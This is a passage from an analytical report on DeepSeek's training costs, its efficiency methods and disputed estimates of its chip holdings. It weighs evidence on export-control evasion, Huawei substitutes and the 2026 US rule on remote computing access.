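Amodei argued that V3's low cost should not have surprised anyone. In remarks quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*, he said training costs for a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year, so by early 2025 a model as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost a third or a quarter as much as Sonnet had. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two worse than Sonnet, so a cost one-eighth of Sonnet's would still have fit the trend.

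Amodei's argument is hard to test without Sonnet's exact cost. V3 would have beaten his trend only if Sonnet had cost more than about $45 million, and the public figure is only "tens of millions". Amodei also chose the twofold handicap, and he runs a competitor of DeepSeek. But SemiAnalysis used the same fourfold rate and also expected costs to keep falling quickly.

Allen took a similar view in the CSIS paper. He compared the trend to Moore's law, the rule that chips become about twice as good for the same money every two years. People could use it to predict better chips without knowing which company would make them. Similarly, Allen thought somebody was likely to reach V3's level of efficiency, and the surprise was that a Chinese laboratory did.

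The prices DeepSeek charged made the change look larger than it was. R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's comparable o1 cost $60. Epoch AI attributed most of that gap to OpenAI's profit margins. SemiAnalysis pointed out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) treats V3 as evidence that better methods can raise performance even without better chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on H100s, eleven times as many as V3, and performed no better. Most of that difference arises because Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, also eleven times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. V3 uses fewer parameters per token because of its mixture-of-experts design, which was already several years old. Epoch AI's comparison with the smaller Llama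 3 70B is more favourable to DeepSeek, because that model took about twice as much computation as V3 and performed much worse.

DeepSeek improved the mixture-of-experts design, in which some experts tend to receive too many tokens while others are left idle. Engineers usually correct this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. For V3, DeepSeek relied mainly on a small adjustable number added to each expert's selection score. After every training step, the software lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. This affects which experts receive a token but not how much weight their outputs get.

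American companies publish less, so it is harder to establish how much of this was new to them. DeepSeek said it was the first to validate FP8 training on an extremely large model, while SemiAnalysis said leading American laboratories had used FP8 for some time. Allen considered the cost unsurprising but concluded that some of DeepSeek's methods were new and that researchers elsewhere had reproduced its results. Huan Sun, an AI researcher quoted by Scientific American, said almost all reinforcement-learning work on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1.

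Later evidence suggests that rapid cost declines are normal. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The decline is about 75-fold a year when models first reach a score and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, which range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year depending on the test and the level of performance.

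These studies measure what users pay to run models, so they can't confirm Amodei's fourfold rate for training. Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits. Still, the studies suggest that V3's cost would have stood out less a year or two later, no matter who trained it.

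## How many chips DeepSeek had, and whether export controls held it back

DeepSeek has publicly described two of its chip holdings, the 10,000 A100s of Fire-Flyer 2 and the 2,048 H800s it used to train V3. Every other figure is an outsider's estimate, an accusation, or a remark in a leaked document that the company has not confirmed. The table lists them by date and, where possible, converts them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated computing speed.

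| Date | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10,000 A100s | about 3,200 | Disclosed |
| December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | about 2,000 | Disclosed |
| January 2025 | about 50,000 H100s, H800s and H20s | about 25,000 | Estimated by SemiAnalysis |
| April 2025 | tens of thousands of restricted chips | unknown | Alleged by a House committee |
| February 2026 | Nvidia Blackwell chips, number not given | unknown | Alleged by an unnamed US official |
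| May 2026 | the equivalent of about 20,000 "H-series" chips | about 20,000 | Alleged: leaked transcript, unconfirmed |
| May 2026 | 16,000 Huawei Ascend 950s, allocated | about 8,000 | Alleged: same transcript |
| Planned | at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs | about 80,000 | Alleged: press report of a plan |

Some rows overlap, so adding them up would count the same chips twice.

### Two counts that conflict

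In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, including 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. The other 30,000 or so would be H20s, Nvidia's replacement for the H800 in China. The H20 has about 15% of an H100's computing speed, although its large, fast memory suits it to running trained models. In computing speed, the estimated total is equivalent to 24,500 H100s (10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 × 0.15), about half of what people assumed when they read the estimate as 50,000 H100s.

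Zhang gives a lower count in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reporting that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips in May 2026 and that most had arrived in the previous two months. The figure comes from minutes, seen by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, of a meeting Liang held with investors on 20 May during DeepSeek's first outside fundraising. A transcript of the meeting spread online that July.

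DeepSeek has not authenticated the record of the meeting, but some reporting supports it. According to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026), the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily obtained a record and said an institution involved in the investment had vouched for it. DeepSeek also suspended a second fundraising round days after the leak. In *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, Fan and Li (2026) cite people familiar with the matter who attributed this partly to Liang's frustration over reports of what he had told investors. The meeting very probably took place, but the individual numbers are less certain because a transcription error could have changed any of them.

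The two totals, 24,500 and 20,000, are similar but describe dates more than a year apart. If most of the 20,000 arrived between March and May 2026, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents before that, less than half of what SemiAnalysis had estimated more than a year earlier. The A100s and H800s that DeepSeek has disclosed amount to about 5,200 H100-equivalents, which is consistent with a total below 10,000.

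Undelivered orders can't explain the difference. SemiAnalysis described many of the H20s as still on order, and Washington began requiring licences for that chip in April 2025, but all 30,000 H20s amount to only 4,500 H100-equivalents. Without them, the estimate is still 20,000, all H100s and H800s.

Sharing might explain more of the gap, because SemiAnalysis counted chips that DeepSeek and High-Flyer used jointly, while Liang was describing DeepSeek to people buying a stake in it. But High-Flyer, the hedge fund, would then have had to keep more than half of the H100s and H800s for itself, and Liang had said in 2023 that quantitative investing alone needed only a few cards. Liang may also have left out rented chips, or chips whose origin he preferred not to discuss. Or SemiAnalysis, which relied on anonymous sources, may have guessed too high. No public record shows which of these explanations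 is right.

It is also unclear whether Liang's 20,000 included the 16,000 Huawei Ascends. According to Epoch AI, an Ascend 950 has about half the speed of an H100 on paper. If the Ascends were included, DeepSeek's Nvidia chips came to only about 12,000 H100-equivalents.

Zhang also reports that DeepSeek believed it trailed the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months and had achieved comparable results with about one twentieth of their computing power. If Liang was comparing total chip holdings, a leading American laboratory would have had about 400,000 H100-equivalents. That figure looks too low, since it is less than 2% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 alone. Liang may have meant the computing power that goes into a model, or may have been speaking loosely.

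### Allegations of evasion

SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepSeek had access to 10,000 H100s implied that the company had got around the export controls, or at least used gaps in them. Nvidia could not lawfully sell H100s to China after October 2022, so DeepSeek would have had to get them through intermediaries or use them in data centres abroad, where Chinese companies could still rent them legally.

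In April 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on China alleged that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of restricted chips. Nvidia replied that it followed the government's directions on what it could sell and where. The committee's wording covered chips that were restricted by then, including H800s bought lawfully before October 2023, so its figure is not a count of smuggled chips.

Two days later, the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) reported "no technical evidence" that the company had circumvented the controls. Its researchers could not confirm that DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800s, but they calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on them. They explained that a finished model is poor evidence of the hardware used to train it. To check DeepSeek's account, investigators would have to buy the same chips, recreate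 its low-level code and see whether training sped up as much as the company said, which would be slow and expensive. Simulation would not be conclusive. The researchers recommended looking at power consumption, materials and staffing instead. Their finding supports DeepSeek's account of V3 but does little to establish whether the company had other chips elsewhere.

In February 2026, an unnamed senior US official made a more specific accusation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, and the United States had not allowed its sale to China. The official declined to say how the government got this information. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. The official may well have seen intelligence, but outsiders can't assess it.

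According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said in the leaked transcript that bigger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He did not specify which chips, how many or whose rules they broke, and the quotation is translated from an unauthenticated record. If it is accurate, it comes close to an admission and makes the Blackwell allegation more plausible.

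SemiAnalysis's latest argument uses trade statistics. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports shipping to China. Taiwan records the country it sends a server to, while China records the country that made it. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but not as an export to China in Taiwan's.

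The mismatch proves little by itself, since companies also ship ordinary servers lawfully by the same routes and under the same customs code. The prices are better evidence, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Using wider data, they estimate that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, about 500 times the power draw of Fire-Flyer 2.

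Even the prices don't show whether a server was smuggled or licensed, and the US government had licensed some sales of the H200, a faster Hopper chip. Large-scale smuggling still seems the most likely explanation, but the figures are for China as a whole, with no data on DeepSeek.

### Whether a shortage slowed DeepSeek

In July 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was chips, not money. By May 2026 he was apparently short of both. 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), a digest of the transcript by the news outlet Jiemian, quotes him as saying that DeepSeek wanted to train larger models and that only a lack of computing power prevented it. He thought the shortage also held back Chinese researchers, who could run fewer experiments and so learned less.

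At the same meeting, Liang said the largest models used about 800 billion parameters at a time, compared with tens of billions for China's most advanced, according to Zhang. DeepSeek could not have afforded to train a model of that size even if it had spent all of its new funding, more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), on computing. 界面新闻 reports that it also could not pay American prices for high-quality labelled data, and that half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. Export controls can make chips more expensive, which would explain some of the trouble paying for computing, but they hardly explain the trouble paying for data.

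Liang was asking for money to buy chips, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. His 2024 complaint is more persuasive because DeepSeek had no outside investors to impress then.

DeepSeek was also short of chips because other Chinese companies had far more. Export controls limit the total supply but don't determine how Chinese companies divide it. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports an estimate by an analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing. It also gives IFP's projection of about a million H100-equivalents in overseas centres by the end of 2026. Together, the figures imply a total of about 3.3 million, of which DeepSeek's 20,000 would be 0.6%. Liang complained to investors that too many Chinese companies were developing their own models, which left each with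 less computing.

By November 2026 users were noticing a shortage too. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, describes reports that DeepSeek had cut off long conversations for non-paying users and imposed daily caps and a limit on message length. These measures saved computing power, but they are weak evidence about export controls, because any company with a popular free service may ration it, and the chips used to answer users are not necessarily the ones needed for training.

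### Huawei as a substitute

Huawei's chips gave DeepSeek a way around the American rules, but trying to train on them seems to have delayed it. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. Persistent technical problems prevented a successful run, so the company went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascends to run the model. This is the most concrete report of a chip problem delaying a DeepSeek model. Pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips was apparently part of the cause, so the delay can't be attributed entirely to American policy.

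DeepSeek released a preview of that successor, V4, in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascend. Reuters reported that some of the training ran on Ascend chips. Cunningham points out that this could mean the later stages, in which a model mostly generates and scores answers, rather than the far more demanding pre-training. He calculates that 16,000 Ascends could have served DeepSeek's users and handled much of the later training. No public evidence establishes that V4 was pre-trained on Huawei chips, and DeepSeek still appears to reserve Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

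According to the transcript, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek those 16,000 chips, though DeepSeek had reportedly wanted 200,000. Liang valued the 16,000 at about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cunningham considers that four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. Training depends more on arithmetic speed and constant communication between chips. The ratio for training is eight or ten to one, so 16,000 Ascends would replace only about 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's best Blackwells.

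ChinaTalk reports that Liang also described DeepSeek's Huawei purchases mainly as support for a domestic industry. This is hard to reconcile with the reported demand for 200,000 chips, because a company would be unlikely to want that many just to show support.

DeepSeek has since planned a much larger Huawei cluster. Outlook Business, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of the newer Ascend 950DTs. On paper they would have four times the computing speed of everything Liang described in May. DeepSeek intends to use them mainly to run models and has no current plan to train on them, but it wants to move more training to Chinese chips eventually. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang told investors this was a major priority and expected Huawei's first training chips as early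 as the fourth quarter of 2026.

Huawei may not be able to deliver quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so DeepSeek's order would take half the year's production. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips quickly. Huawei has been using up foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Chinese manufacturers still make little of their own. Epoch AI expects all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. American export controls on chipmaking equipment also limit DeepSeek even when it buys Chinese chips, because they prevent Huawei's manufacturing partner from matching the density of Nvidia's chips.

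### What Chinese companies trained anyway

The best counter-evidence comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. Meituan trained it on over 35 trillion tokens, which takes about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as V3 took.

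Cunningham finds Meituan's account technically feasible. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which points to an older Ascend model or something similar, and 50,000 of those could have finished the training run in about a month. A shortage of Nvidia chips no longer prevents a Chinese company from training a model larger than V3.

Meituan has not disclosed how efficiently the chips worked or how much time it lost to failures, and LongCat performs worse than the leading models. Calling the hardware "domestic" may also overstate how much of it was made in China. Epoch AI notes that much of Huawei's Ascend production to date has relied on foreign components, including processor dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

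Cunningham also estimates how long it would take to train a model on the scale of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026 and some Western commentators consider close to the frontier. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days, while the same number of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory finish in five. A company can wait 49 days for one final run, but slow training does more harm during the experiments beforehand. Liang said the chip shortage hurt DeepSeek at that stage, and on this evidence he was probably right.

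### The rule on remote access

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the chip ban by renting Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring data centres outside the United States to get a licence before supplying significant computing power to Chinese clients. The rule took effect three days later.

The first effects were on investment. Tencent's president said the rule could delay a future generation of its model, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data centre plans. Kok and colleagues also report that bankers paused a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site meant for ByteDance. Before the rule, IFP expected overseas capacity available to Chinese companies to grow from one million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents during 2027, so the rule may affect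 that growth more than existing capacity.

DeepSeek may be less exposed than its rivals, since SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that it mostly ran its own data centres. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, still lists it among the laboratories that tighter restrictions could slow. The indirect effect could be serious, because companies that lose capacity abroad will compete for chips at home. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues said DeepSeek already faced waits of more than a year for the newest chips there.

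The rule also has gaps. Nanos and colleagues wrote in December that Chinese companies could still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A licence requirement for data centres also does not affect chips already smuggled into China.

### Records that would settle the count

A stock-market prospectus would probably be the best evidence on DeepSeek's chip count. Fan and Li reported in July 2026 that DeepSeek had begun preparing to go public, although ChinaTalk says Liang postponed those plans after the leak. A prospectus would normally show the value of the company's equipment, its rental commitments and its dealings with High-Flyer. Those details would help test whether the counts conflict because the two companies share chips.

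Sales records from Nvidia and its distributors for late 2022 and 2023 could show how many H800s High-Flyer and DeepSeek bought lawfully. Serial numbers could show whether any H100s or Blackwells had reached them through other buyers. Electricity records would provide a rougher check, since an H100 in a server can draw up to 700 watts. At full load, 10,000 undisclosed H100s could add about 7 megawatts, more than twice what all of Fire-Flyer 2 uses.
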